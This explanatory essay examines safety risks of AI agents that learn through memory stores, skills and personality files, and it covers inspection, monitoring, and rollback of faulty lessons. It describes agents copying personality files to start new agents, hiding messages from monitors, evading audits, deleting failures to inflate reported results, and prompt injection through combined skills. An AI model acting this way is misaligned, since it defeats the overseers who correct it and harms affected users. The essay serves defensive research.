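An agent might begin to reflect when its values conflict. Suppose a customer will buy a lamp only if it arrives by Friday, and the shop's agent knows that it probably won't. The agent has to choose between honesty and the sale. If it chooses honesty and writes "Honesty comes before sales" in its memory, later copies can follow that rule without reconsidering the conflict. That rule would be welcome, but "A sale comes before honesty" would persist in the same way.

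An agent also has reason to reflect when it faces an unfamiliar situation and can't tell what people would want, or when its understanding of the world changes. The essay gives the example of the philosopher Derek Parfit, who concluded that personal identity consists only of psychological continuity, and then argued that it makes no sense to care greatly about one's own future while being indifferent to other people's. An AI system that changed its view of consciousness might similarly change its view of whose welfare matters.

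Some developers encourage models to reflect on their values. In its constitution for Claude, which describes the values it wants the model to have, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will examine those values and endorse them. But the result of such reflection is hard to predict. The researcher Richard Ngo uses the term "value systematization" for the process by which an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. For example, a person with ordinary moral views might come to care mainly about total welfare. This could lead them to care more about animals or, in an extreme form, to believe that killing is justified if it ends suffering.

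Herd calls a similar process "value crystallization" and thinks the final values may depend on the path an agent takes. If so, two copies of the same model that start with empty stores could end up with different values just because they worked on different problems.

Nobody has shown that this happens in deployed agents, and the essay notes that other researchers disagree with its account of what would trigger it. The nearest real example is the shared notebook at Anthropic. An agent considered whether its work was right and saved its conclusion, and others acted on the same conclusion. Because the notebook was in plain language, a person could identify the problem by reading it, but an entry's wording doesn't always reveal its effect.

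### Personality files

For some agents, the harness starts each session by loading a file that describes the agent's character, aims and working habits. *Personality Self-Replication*, by Egg Syntax, describes a scenario in which an agent copies such files and starts new agents with them in context, and the new agents could then do the same.

Copying these files is far easier than stealing a model's weights. Anthropic limits how quickly data can leave its most sensitive systems, so that moving several terabytes of weights would take longer and be easier to detect. A 50-kilobyte personality file is tens of millions of times smaller, so such a limit would hardly slow it down. The essay describes this as one way text may be more dangerous than learning in the weights, but treats shared memories that people can't read as a greater concern.

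The file still needs a model to interpret it. An agent might pay for access to a model or download a public one, but a different model could respond to the same text differently. The evidence on this is mixed. The Moltbook file made four models more cautious, so some dispositions can transfer between models. But Lenton and colleagues found that one model's notes were almost useless to a much smaller model.

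### How companies assess the risk

Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview discusses how misalignment might spread between instances. It focuses on unusual text that brings out misaligned behaviour and on complex plans for causing a major incident. An instance that came across such text while programming could pass it on through shared code or internal messages, or ask users to post it online.

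Anthropic considers this risk low because automated monitors or employees see much of the text in these channels, and because recent models are bad at writing in codes that monitors can't decipher. The company thinks someone would probably come across a large piece of such text if it reached hundreds of instances over a few days. It also thinks the first attempts might alert people to the problem without spreading far enough to do harm.

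The shared notebook partly supports this reasoning, since someone found the problem within three days. But that person looked because progress was slow. The automated scores had not revealed the problem, and readable text offers little protection if nobody reads it. The attack on Hugging Face lasted days and involved hundreds of agents, although OpenAI's safeguards may have differed from Anthropic's. thezvi adds that Anthropic accidentally gave models internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs and discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted a review.

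Mallen largely agrees with Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview, because the model isn't good enough at carrying out long, secret plans. He expects this limitation to disappear soon. His main criticism is that the report's overall conclusions don't address the section on spread, and implicitly treat the model's motives at the start of deployment as typical of its motives later on. He proposes that Anthropic discuss how stable those motives are, and add spread between instances to its list of pathways to serious harm.

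He found no discussion of such spread in the corresponding documents for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1, xAI's Grok 4.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark. He names the Mythos report as the only exception, but Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report already had a section with the same title.

Anthropic's next report appeared on 14 August 2026 and covers the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report raised the estimated risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", mainly because of the cybersecurity incidents. It lists eight pathways to serious harm, such as poisoning the training data of future models, but doesn't include the spread of aims between instances. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the relevant chapter for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes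 settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they worked only from the report and so had no separate evidence about how aims spread.

The August report defines misalignment as a property of a computation that a model performs in a given context. By this definition, a model with the same approved weights could be aligned when using one store and misaligned when using another. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates as "low" the expected harm from undiscovered severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. The company is less confident in this rating than in its claim that the models have no severe misalignment across most contexts. thezvi thinks the rating is probably right for now but finds the arguments for it weak, because they rest mostly on Anthropic's past experience with its models.

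## What inspection can and cannot find

Reading the agents' shared notebook was enough for Anthropic to find out why progress had slowed, but other kinds of stored learning are harder to inspect. Four questions help to compare them:

1. Can a person read the entry as it sits in the store?
2. Can a person see why the agent or the harness retrieved it?
3. Can a person remove it and leave the rest of the agent unchanged?
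4. Does the agent's written reasoning show how it used the entry?

The table applies these questions to a Markdown note (plain text with simple formatting marks), a skill written as code, an embedding index and a LoRA adapter.

| Form | Readable | Retrieval explained | Detachable | Use visible in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markdown note | Yes | Mostly, if the log shows which file the agent opened | Yes | Sometimes |
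| Code skill | Yes, for a programmer | Partly, through the description that matched the task | Yes, unless other skills call it | The log shows each call, but not always the reason for it |
| Embedding index | The text is, the vectors aren't | Only as a similarity score | Yes, if the text and its vector go together | Sometimes |
| LoRA adapter | No | Yes, if the harness picks it by name | Only as a whole | No |

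In the shop example, the replacement rule had a similarity of 0.89 to the message about the chipped mug. An inspector can see that score, but a real score is computed from hundreds of numbers that a person can't interpret. The harness can log which adapter it loaded, but the adapter then affects every token and gives the agent no text to cite.

It is hard to tell whether an agent used a note, even when everything else can be inspected. The agent may read a note about gift wrapping, never mention it, and still promise a later delivery because of it. A better check is to run the same request with and without the note, several times each because the model's output is partly random. This shows whether the note made a difference, but someone must first suspect that the note matters.

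### DeChant's principles

Before most agents had much memory, *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) proposed four principles for storing what an agent has done: people should be able to interpret the memories, users should be able to add and delete them, the format should let users detach them from the rest of the system, and the agent should not be able to edit them.

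DeChant expects that many memories will be too large to keep as raw video or text. People would then have to inspect a compressed record indirectly, by requesting a summary of the dangerous actions in it or asking questions such as "what was different this time?" The summaries and answers would be only as reliable as the system that produces them. A summary that omits the seven-day limit would mislead an inspector just as it misleads the agent.

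Users can add memories of events that never happened to the agent. For example, a shop could insert a record of a bad refund as a warning. An agent whose memories sit in a separate store may be unable to use them as flexibly as humans use theirs, because human memories are spread across many parts of the brain.

The ban on editing by the agent is meant to stop it from falsifying the record. Suppose the shop rewards its agent for the number of complaints it reports as resolved, and the agent compiles the report from memory. The agent could raise the number faster by deleting the failures than by resolving more complaints. DeChant admits that this principle is in some tension with easy editing by users, since the agent can usually change any file that a person can change with one command.

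Agents that learn by writing their own notes break the rule every time they save a lesson. Enforcing the rule strictly would prevent dreaming and most uses of Anthropic's memory tool, and outdated entries would remain until a person or program removed them.

One solution is to keep two layers. The harness saves a transcript of each task, which the agent can read but can't change, and the agent writes and revises notes based on the transcripts. DeChant's principle then holds for the transcripts but not for the notes. An inspector can check each note against the transcript, much as dreaming did with the wrong note about the mountain in Pokémon. The transcripts take up space and contain customers' private details, so a shop would still need a way to delete some of them.

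### What reviewers can check in a skill

Static analysis examines a skill's files without running them. A program searches for known suspicious patterns or traces whether a script sends a password it has read to an outside address. *SkillsMetric* (Chen and Ji, 2026) tested such a system on 2,266 skills with 16 types of attack. The system detected 93 per cent of attempts to steal data but only 42 per cent of manipulative instructions in ordinary language. It detected none of the attacks that destroyed files with common shell commands, because harmless skills use the same commands.

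Static analysis also can't determine what a skill is for. A tool for testing a company's security may have a legitimate reason to read passwords. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) flagged 26.1 per cent of the skills it analysed, so it treats this figure as a count of patterns that need review. Scanners built on different assumptions also give conflicting results for the same skill, so *Context Matters* (2026) treats their results as alerts rather than labels.

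A model reviewer can compare what a skill does with what it is supposed to do, but it can also raise false alarms. *SkillSecurer* (2026) reports that its reviewer, running on Claude Sonnet 5, raised 87 flags across 130 skills that were probably harmless. Many of the flags were for choices that look risky only out of context.

Running the skill adds evidence that reading can't supply. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, had an agent try out each skill in a sandbox, a sealed test environment, with dummy files. The agent skipped dangerous steps, such as sending data out, and recorded what the skill had asked for. A model then judged the skill from its text, the static findings and the sandbox record. The researchers compared this system with a scanner from Cisco on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills:

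| System | Malicious skills caught (of 80) | Harmless skills flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco scanner | 73 | 33 |
| Cisco scanner with a small model | 68 | 40 |
| Text, static findings and sandbox | 68 | 5 |

Measures of accuracy often combine two rates. Precision (P) is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of real problems that raise an alarm. Their combination is

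F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The model's F1 was 0.70 with the skill's text alone, 0.85 with the sandbox record added, and 0.89 with the static findings added as well. But a clean sandbox run doesn't prove that a skill is harmless. The agent chooses which steps to try, so a skill that causes harm only on Fridays, or only when it finds a real customer database, could pass.

Most flawed skills probably result from carelessness rather than malice. In *Scan Before You Install*, Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues (2026) scanned 1,587 skills from popular software projects for unintended weaknesses. Their system uses a model to check each suspected weakness against three conditions. The behaviour must be part of the skill, not a quoted example. Text that the user doesn't control, such as a web page, must be able to influence the agent's actions. The result must go beyond what the user authorised. A skill for handling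 returns that told the agent to follow any instructions on a courier's website would meet all three conditions.

On a benchmark, this verification reduced the share of harmless skills wrongly flagged from 33.5 to 4.6 per cent. In the real projects, three outside analysts confirmed 53 of the 59 findings, but rated 41 of those 53 as low in severity. They also read 52 skills in full and found nine weaknesses, eight of which the scanner had caught. In the ninth, an installer fetched text from a registry, and that text became standing instructions for later sessions. A reviewer who reads only the skill's own files does not see such text, just as someone reading the agent Ash's memory would have seen only a link.

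### Harmless alone, harmful together

Gandhi and colleagues describe two skills by different authors. One is a backup skill that copies login keys into a shared folder, and the other is a debugging skill that uploads recent files from that folder to a public site. Each has a legitimate purpose, but an agent that runs the first and then the second publishes the keys.

Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, write the risk of such a sequence as

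r = a × q

where a is the probability that the agent follows the sequence and q the probability that the sequence then does harm. If an agent runs the backup and debugging skills together in 2 per cent of tasks, and the folder contains keys in half of those, r is 0.01. A review of either skill by itself would put the risk at zero.

They tested three ways in which one skill can make another dangerous:

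- In capability flow, one skill finds a target and another acts on it. Harm occurred in as many as 33.6 per cent of trials, compared with almost none when the agent used each skill separately.
- In trust transfer, a favourable result from a security check makes the agent less careful about a later step, such as installing a program. With four of five models, the attack succeeded more than 96 per cent of the time.
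- In authorisation confusion, the agent treats a remark such as "this request appears documented" as permission. The share of risky requests it approved rose from 15.7 to 27.0 per cent.

The researchers designed these combinations to be harmful, so the rates don't show how common the problem is. Gandhi and colleagues found two dangerous combinations among the 1,587 real skills. One paired a skill that searches old conversations with a skill that posts to Slack. An attacker's hidden instruction, saved in an old conversation, could make the agent send an unauthorised message. GPT-5.2-Codex sent the message in 2 of 12 runs and GLM-5 in 7 of 12. The scanner had found nothing wrong with any of the four skills involved when it checked them individually.

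Notes can combine in the same way. DeChant points out that a large set of examples in a model's context can override its safety training, and that a search might accidentally assemble such a set from an agent's memories. The repair strategies that made a coding agent more willing to write malware may be an example, since they came from harmless work.

A single accurate memory can also be dangerous in a new setting. In another of DeChant's examples, a household robot sees its owner fetch sugar from the neighbour's flat. Later, when someone asks it to bake, it goes into the flat by itself, because it never understood that the owner had asked permission. An inspector would find nothing false in the robot's record of the visit, and to spot the problem would have to foresee how the robot might use that record when asked to bake.

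### The hours that review would take

A store can be perfectly readable and still contain more than people have time to read. In *Routed Continual Learning* (2026), the instructions for extracting lessons allow a model to write up to three entries after each task. Suppose the shop runs fifty copies of its agent, each copy handles 40 requests a day, and each request produces three entries. If a reviewer needs one minute per entry, the daily work is

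50 × 40 × 3 × 1 minute = 6,000 minutes = 100 hours

This would take between twelve and thirteen people working full time. If the agents instead saved one entry for every ten requests, one person could read the day's 200 entries in under three and a half hours. How often agents save entries therefore matters as much as the format.

Checking combinations of entries takes far longer than checking single entries. A store with 1,000 entries contains 499,500 pairs (1,000 × 999 / 2). At one minute per pair, checking them all would take 8,325 hours, or about four years of full-time work. Some harmful combinations also involve three or more entries.

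Models read much faster than people. The model that Gandhi and colleagues used reviewed the instructions of 1,553 skills in 55 minutes, with four requests running at a time. A shop could have a model read everything and people read only what it flags. But if the model flagged harmless notes as often as the system by Truong-Le and colleagues flagged harmless skills, 6,000 notes a day would produce about 500 false alarms, which would take people more than eight hours to read. At the basic Cisco scanner's rate, there would be 3,300 false alarms. People would also never see the entries that the model wrongly passed.

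Random checks can reveal some of these misses. Reading a random 5 per cent of the entries would take five hours a day and have only a 5 per cent chance of including any particular harmful entry. It would be better to start with the entries that reach the most tasks, such as text the harness loads into every session, and with instructions that came from outside the shop.

### Checking what a search returns

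An operator can also wait until a search returns an entry, when the request is known and only a few entries matter. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor for this moment as part of their study of how drift grows with the store. It works in four steps:

1. It picks out the people, organisations and attributes in the request and in each retrieved entry.
2. It compares them. A warning sign is an entry that shares an attribute with the request, such as diabetes, but concerns a different patient.
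3. It adds information about the search, including similarity scores, the age of the entries and how many sources they came from.
4. It predicts whether the answer will contain a violation caused by memory.

If the monitor predicts no violation, the agent answers normally. Otherwise, the harness can remove the suspect entries, have the agent answer without memory, or send the case for verification.

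The monitor caught nearly all the violations in both invented workplaces, with a recall of 0.970 for the medical practice and 0.984 for the university registry. It achieved this without rules written for either field, and had a higher F1 than monitors based on American privacy law. But its F1 was only 0.692 and 0.573. Rearranging the formula for F1 gives the precision:

P = F1 × R / (2R − F1)

This comes to about 0.54 for the medical practice and 0.40 for the registry, so nearly half the alarms at the practice and about three fifths at the registry were false. These figures are approximate because the published scores are averages over eight memory designs.

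The real share of false alarms is probably higher. The monitor was scored against labels from a model acting as judge. Al-Tawaha and colleagues had a person check a sample of those labels, and the person agreed with only 62 per cent of the violations that the judge had attributed to memory in the medical practice, and 29 per cent in the registry. In one case, the judge had labelled it a violation when a student received his own academic record. If the alarms scored as correct include such errors at the same rate, only about 33 per cent of the monitor's alarms in the medical practice were justified (0.54 × 0.62), and about 12 per cent in the registry (0.40 × 0.29).

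The monitor's recall remains high after this correction. The person found no violations caused by memory that the judge had missed, so the monitor would still have caught about 95 per cent of the real ones even if every case it missed was real.

A medical practice may accept an unnecessary check to avoid revealing another patient's illness. For the shop, a false alarm could lead the agent to ignore the express-replacement rule and make a customer wait ten days. The monitor also targets a particular kind of mistake. It might miss a coding agent's own note that exposes passwords, because that note belongs to the current task and matches it perfectly.

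### Testing a course over time

Developers usually test the safety of one version of an agent before release and assume that it will stay the same. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues argue that this assumption fails for any agent that learns after release, including one with fixed weights and an external store (*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, 2026). Copies of the same agent meet different users and gradually start to behave differently. Testing each copy after every change would be ideal but isn't feasible.

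They propose testing how an agent's behaviour changes over time. Testers would run the agent through many long simulated histories, each with many sessions. They could script the requests, use simulated customers who react to what the agent does, or let the agent choose some of its own tasks. At regular intervals they would switch off learning and measure what the agent can do and what it tends to do.

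The results would show what kinds of behaviour the agent can develop and how often. They could also be used to train a program that predicts how a working agent's behaviour will develop, so that an operator can step in early. Testing at intervals matters because behaviour can change suddenly. A single test at round 50 would have given no warning about the simulated service agent that learned to give refunds.

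Pacchiardi and colleagues ran no experiment to test this proposal, and they discuss two reasons it might fail. One is that small differences may grow, as they do in the weather. If one customer happens to give a high rating for an unjustified refund, the agent may save a lesson that changes hundreds of later decisions, each of which produces new entries. A simulation without that customer would produce different decisions and entries.

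An agent may also settle into one of several stable patterns. Entries that the agent retrieves often can shape the new ones it writes, which makes similar entries even more likely to turn up. One copy of the shop's agent might become generous in this way and another strict. A single bad history is enough to show that a bad pattern exists, but no number of good ones can rule it out. If 3 per cent of possible histories end badly, the chance that 100 simulated ones all go well is

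0.97^100 ≈ 0.05

so 100 clean runs would still leave room for a failure rate of almost 3 per cent.

A store built up over several months is also hard to imitate for more practical reasons. DeChant notes that nobody can know an agent's memories before release, because they depend on what people and other agents do. The two invented workplaces in the drift study each had about 4,000 interactions over 670 simulated days, and the researchers' models needed detailed records to keep the stories consistent. The shop's fifty copies would handle that many requests in two days and about 360,000 in half a year. Customers would also change their habits once they learned how the agent responds.

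Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that developers could make the problem easier by limiting how much an agent learns between tests, or by pausing its learning when its behaviour becomes hard to predict.

An operator can also copy an external store. Each week, the shop could run the drift study's kind of test on a read-only copy of its live store, with real entries instead of imitations. The agent would keep no memory of the test, which matters because DeChant warns that an agent might learn when audits happen and what they contain, and use this to evade them. However, each test covers only what the store holds that week. If every customer had a separate store, the shop would have thousands to copy and could test only a sample.

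## Resetting the weights and rolling back the store

Suppose a weekly test finds that the shop's agents have begun to refund damaged goods without asking for a photograph. The operator has two saved versions to return to, the vetted checkpoint θ\* and an earlier copy of the store, M_s. There are four possible actions on the agent (θ, M):

| Action | Result | What it restores | What it loses | Faults that can survive |
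|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (θ, M) | Nothing | Nothing | All of them |
| Reset the weights | (θ\*, M) | The approved model | Anything learned through training since approval | Every bad entry in the store |
| Roll back the store | (θ, M_s) | The entries as they stood at time s | Good entries, corrections and deletions made since then | Changes to the weights, and entries that were already bad |
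| Both | (θ\*, M_s) | An earlier state of the whole agent | Both kinds of learning | Flaws in θ\*, old bad entries, and causes outside the agent |

The shop's agents have run on θ\* since approval, so θ = θ\* and resetting the weights changes nothing. Any fault the agents have acquired since then must lie in the store or its surroundings, such as the harness, a tool, or a web page that an entry links to. The weights may still contribute, because a note can trigger a weakness in them that testers missed, but a reset would leave that weakness in place.

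Resetting the weights undoes fine-tuning and removes any added adapter, but the notes the altered model wrote stay in the store.

Resetting the weights and rolling back the store returns the agent to the state it was in before it went wrong. But if the false refund policy came from a customer's email that is still in the inbox, the agent can read the email and save the policy again. So the operator also has to find the cause. In the meantime, the operator can make the store read-only, so the agent keeps its lessons but can't save new ones based on the fault.

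### A false lesson on day 30

Let 100 copies of the agent share a store, with each copy adding 5 entries a day for 90 days. The store then holds 100 × 5 × 90 = 45,000 entries. The last entry on day 30 wrongly says that damaged goods need no photograph, and nobody notices until the end of day 90. (These numbers are invented.)

A full rollback to just before that entry also discards everything the agents wrote afterwards:

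100 × 5 × 60 = 30,000 entries

That is two thirds of the store. But suppose the store's records show that 2 per cent of the later entries derive from the false lesson. The operator can then remove the lesson and

0.02 × 30,000 = 600 entries

and keep the other 29,400. Every day of delay adds 500 entries to the cost of a full rollback and about 10 to the cost of selective removal. If the shop had found the error after two days, a full rollback would have cost only 1,000 entries, and tracing the effects might not have been worth the trouble.

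Losing some of the 30,000 entries would do more harm than losing others. If a customer asked the shop on day 50 to delete her address, a full rollback restores it. If an agent noted on day 40 that it had sent a replacement lamp, the rollback erases the note, and the agent might send a second lamp. *Always-On Agents* describes how an agent that restarts from an earlier state may word its requests slightly differently, so that outside systems treat them as new and may, for example, pay twice. The shop should therefore keep orders, payments and permissions in a separate system that a rollback doesn't touch.

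Removing only the false lesson can leave the shop with no rule about photographs. The model may have deleted the correct rule because the false lesson contradicted it, in which case someone would also need to restore the correct rule.

### Tracing what came from an entry

Selective removal depends on provenance, the record of where an entry came from and which earlier entries it was made from. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, built a repair program that uses such records. The harness logs which memories the agent reads and which claims, plans, tool calls and new entries follow from them. Once someone has identified a faulty memory, the program works in four steps:

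1. It follows the recorded links forward to everything the memory may have influenced.
2. It spares any item that also rests on a source the fault didn't affect.
3. It deletes the faulty memory and sets aside derived entries that have no other support and repeat its false details.
4. It reruns the affected steps that the final answer depends on.

The researchers tested this on 150 constructed cases in shopping, travel and customer support, all with GPT-4o. They counted how often each method produced a correct answer. For the cases a method fixed, they repeated the last request with the repaired store to see whether the error came back.

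| Repair | Answer corrected (%) | Error came back (%) | Harmless memories kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty the whole store | 40.7 | 19.7 | 0 |
| Delete the memories the agent had retrieved | 34.0 | 43.1 | 78.9 |
| Let a model decide what to repair | 77.3 | 12.1 | 100 |
| Follow the recorded links | 85.3 | 26.6 | 100 |

Emptying the store corrected fewer than half of the answers, presumably because the agent also needed some of the harmless memories. A rollback would have kept the older ones, but the researchers didn't test that. Following the links corrected the most answers, but the error came back in about a quarter of those cases, mostly where the faulty memory was an outdated fact. Rerunning nearly every step reduced the recurrence rate to 7.1 per cent but took about four times as many model calls.

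The experiment provides little evidence about the shop's 600 derived entries. The program considered 143 derived memories, spared 141 because they had another source, and set none aside. Its rule is lenient because one unaffected source is enough to spare an entry, even if that source supports only part of it. For example, a note might say that damaged goods need no photograph and qualify for express replacement. The supervisor's correction supports the second claim, so the program could keep the whole note.

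*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studies derived items more directly. Its system first takes everything derived from a bad source out of use, then tries to rebuild these items from the remaining sources and puts back only the versions that pass its checks. Six existing memory systems without such a procedure left between 69.8 and 94.3 per cent of affected items in use. With complete provenance, the new system left none, though this follows from its design.

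The system never restored many of the withdrawn items. After a source was deleted, it rebuilt 22.4 per cent of the candidates for repair on one benchmark and 5.1 per cent on the other. The shop will probably lose most of the 600 entries rather than get corrected versions of them.

Small gaps in the records also have large effects. When the researchers removed 1 per cent of the links, 17.7 per cent of the affected items stayed in use, because one missing link hides everything that comes after it. If an item is k links from the source and each link is missing with probability p, the chance of overlooking the item is

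1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.01, the chance that the operator misses a derived entry is about 17 per cent for a chain of 19 links but 3 per cent for a chain of three. If each of the shop's 600 derived entries were three links from the false lesson, the operator would miss about 18 of them.

The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends that anyone who claims to have repaired a store should state which derived items they repaired and tested, and which they couldn't reach.

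### How consolidation erases the trail

Consolidating records can destroy the provenance needed to remove entries selectively. When an agent replaces a detailed record with a short synopsis, which Lam and colleagues call common, the synopsis may keep the lesson but omit the customer, date and message it came from.

Suppose a nightly process merges the shop's 30,000 later entries into pages of ten, and each page lists its ten sources without showing which sentence came from which. If the affected 2 per cent are spread at random, the chance that a page contains at least one of them is

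1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 0.18

About 550 of the 3,000 pages are then suspect, and they contain the lessons of 5,500 entries instead of 600. Fewer pages would be suspect if related entries ended up on the same page. But if the pages list no sources, the operator can't tell which are affected, and a full rollback may be the only safe choice.

The shop can avoid this by keeping the original entries and recording a source for each sentence on a page. It can then rebuild a page without the false lesson.

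### What products and research offer

Two commercial services already keep a history of every change to a stored memory. The table draws on Anthropic's *Using agent memory* and Google Cloud's *Memory revisions*.

| Feature | Anthropic | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| What an operator can roll back | One memory at a time | One memory at a time |
| How | Copy the old text into a new version | Use a rollback command |
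| How long old versions last | 30 days, but recent versions stay longer | 365 days by default |
| After someone deletes the memory | Its versions remain available | Its versions remain for 48 hours |

If the shop found its false lesson on day 90, Anthropic's service might no longer have the day-30 versions of notes that the agents had often rewritten. Anthropic advises customers to export versions they want to keep longer. The 48-hour limit in Google's service matters because the consolidation process can delete a memory that new information seems to contradict. If a false lesson displaced the correct rule this way, the shop would have two days to notice.

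Both services record some provenance. Anthropic's log shows which agent and session a memory came from, according to *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*. In Google's service, developers can label each version with its source, and the history includes the facts a model extracted, as they were before it merged them with older ones. This helps with the problem of merged pages. But neither feature by itself lists all the entries an agent wrote after reading a bad one.

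Anthropic also lets operators make a store read-only. The file system enforces this, so a model can't overwrite the notes even if an attacker persuades it to try. Stores are writable by default, which leaves them open to memory poisoning. An operator can remove a customer's private details by deleting the memory and then redacting its old versions. Redaction erases the text but keeps the record of who changed it and when. With the simpler memory tool, Anthropic leaves storage to the developer, including any version history.

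Size limits can make provenance less precise. Each of Anthropic's stores holds up to 2,000 memories, and a session can use up to eight stores, for at most 16,000 memories at once. To fit its 45,000 entries, the shop would have to put about three in each memory file. Rolling back one file could then remove good entries along with the bad one.

Rolling back memories one at a time can also leave a store inconsistent, for example if a restored index points to a file that no longer exists. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves a snapshot of the whole store after every write. An operator can ask for a rollback in plain language, such as "go back to before the new refund policy", and the system searches short descriptions of past changes to find the right version. The restored store is consistent, but the shop would still lose everything written after that version.

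Little research addresses recovery. *Always-On Agents* classified 435 works on agents with lasting memory or other persistent state. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored material and 200 with writing it, but only 27 offered any form of rollback. The survey found none that reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it required. The 27 also cover different kinds of rollback, from restoring a stored fact to reversing a payment, so even fewer address any one kind.

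The survey describes its collection as a map of the field rather than a complete count, and the field is changing quickly. None of the collected works from before 2025 offered rollback, compared with 9.5 per cent of those from 2026. Two months after the survey, Wang and colleagues published measurements of both success and cost. But another review, *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), points out that researchers still need to test how recovery works with provenance and access control as a store keeps changing.

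### One shared store or many separate ones

Sharing a store spreads lessons quickly. Suppose a certain problem has a 1 per cent chance of coming up for any one copy on a given day. A copy with its own store waits 100 days on average to learn from it. If 100 copies share a store, the chance that at least one of them meets the problem on a given day is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

so all of them have the lesson after 1.6 days on average.

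False lessons spread in the same way. If each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of storing one, the 100 copies store about nine in 90 days, whether or not they share a store. Each false lesson can reach all 100 copies in a shared store, but only the copy that stored it when stores are separate. Rolling back a separate store also discards fewer entries. Returning one copy's store to day 30 discards 5 × 60 = 300 entries, and the other 99 copies lose nothing.

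However, corrections also spread through a shared store. With separate stores, someone has to find nine bad entries in up to nine places, and a copy that handles few returns could keep a false rule for months before it causes visible trouble. Separate stores also give little protection against errors with a shared cause. If customers give higher ratings to agents that offer refunds, each copy could learn this on its own.

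A shared store in which only staff can approve entries limits poisoning, and this compromise can keep much of the speed if each copy also records new lessons in its own store. The shop could also try a new lesson on five copies for a week before giving it to the other 95, much as software companies release an update to a few users first. A lesson that caused immediate errors would then affect only those five, but one whose harm appeared after several months would still reach all 100.

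### When a new model inherits old notes

A store can outlast the model that wrote it. When the shop replaces its approved model θ\* with a newer one, θ′, the agent becomes (θ′, M). Developers may have tested θ′ thoroughly with an empty store, but those tests don't cover how it responds to 45,000 notes from its predecessor.

Old notes may contain workarounds for weaknesses that the new model doesn't have. Suppose the old model often miscounted days, so it wrote, "Send any claim older than five days to a human." The new model counts days correctly, but if it follows the note, it will send those claims to a human unnecessarily. The new model may also take a loosely worded note more literally than the old model did.

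Newer models also tend to write better notes, according to Anthropic, so a new model may inherit notes that are worse than those it would write from the same experience. A successor to Sonnet 4.6, for example, would inherit the untested guesses in Sonnet 4.6's notes. The new model could rewrite the notes, but it should work from the original transcripts where possible, because rewriting from the old notes alone could preserve their errors.

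Before it switches, the shop can test θ′ on the same requests with the old store, a rewritten store and an empty one. If the empty store gives the best results, the old notes are doing more harm than good. If the old store works better on most requests but worse on a few, people can look for the notes responsible for the worse results.

Going back to an older model creates the same problem in reverse. If θ′ turns out to be unsafe and the shop returns to θ\*, the old model is left with notes that θ′ wrote, and the same fault may have affected them. The old model may also be unable to use them, just as Qwen3.5-9B gained almost nothing from the notes of a much larger model. The shop should therefore record which model wrote each entry and save the store just before every change of model.

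### Effects that have left the store

Deleting the false lesson about photographs from the store does not reverse what the agents have already done because of it. By day 90, they have paid refunds, told customers that no photograph is necessary, and perhaps written a returns script that doesn't require one.

*MemTX* (2026) presents a memory system with built-in repair that separates actions an agent can reverse from those it can't. If a false belief about refunds led to a payment, the system withdraws the belief, sets aside the summaries based on it, and records the payment as an effect that has already left the system. A person can then decide whether to ask for the money back. The system labels each tool in advance as reversible or irreversible, but real actions don't always fit these labels. For example, a refund may be easy to cancel until the bank settles it.

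A deleted lesson can return through emails the agent has already sent. A customer who was told by email that she needs no photograph may quote that email in her next complaint. The agent could then treat the quotation as evidence of the shop's policy and save the false lesson again. After a rollback, the shop should search sent messages as well as stored notes, and add a correct entry that warns about the old claim. It should also search its code, because rolling back the agent's store won't change the returns script if that script is kept in the company's ordinary software.

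Training data is the hardest case. Zhao and colleagues tested agents with both a store and an adapter trained on material that later becomes invalid. They measured how much of that material the adapter suppressed and what share of the agents' later actions still relied on invalid information.

| Repair | Invalid material suppressed in the adapter (%) | Actions relying on invalid information (%) |
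|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7 | 100 |
| Store only | 12.5 | 0 |
| Adapter only | 85.7 | 83.4 |
| Both | 86.4 | 0 |

The zeros cover only reliance on invalid items still available in the store and don't show that the adapter had forgotten the material. Repairing the store left the adapter almost unchanged, and most actions still depended on old entries after the adapter was repaired. Even retraining the adapter without the invalid material, which took 8.4 times as much computation as the standard repair, raised suppression only to 91.8 per cent.

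If such an adapter had learned the shop's false lesson, an operator could remove the adapter entirely. A new base model would be harder to repair. Suppose its developer trains it on transcripts from days 30 to 90, and it learns that damaged goods need no photograph. If the tests don't cover returns, the model may pass them and become the new vetted checkpoint. Every reset would then restore the false lesson, even if the shop had deleted the original note long before.
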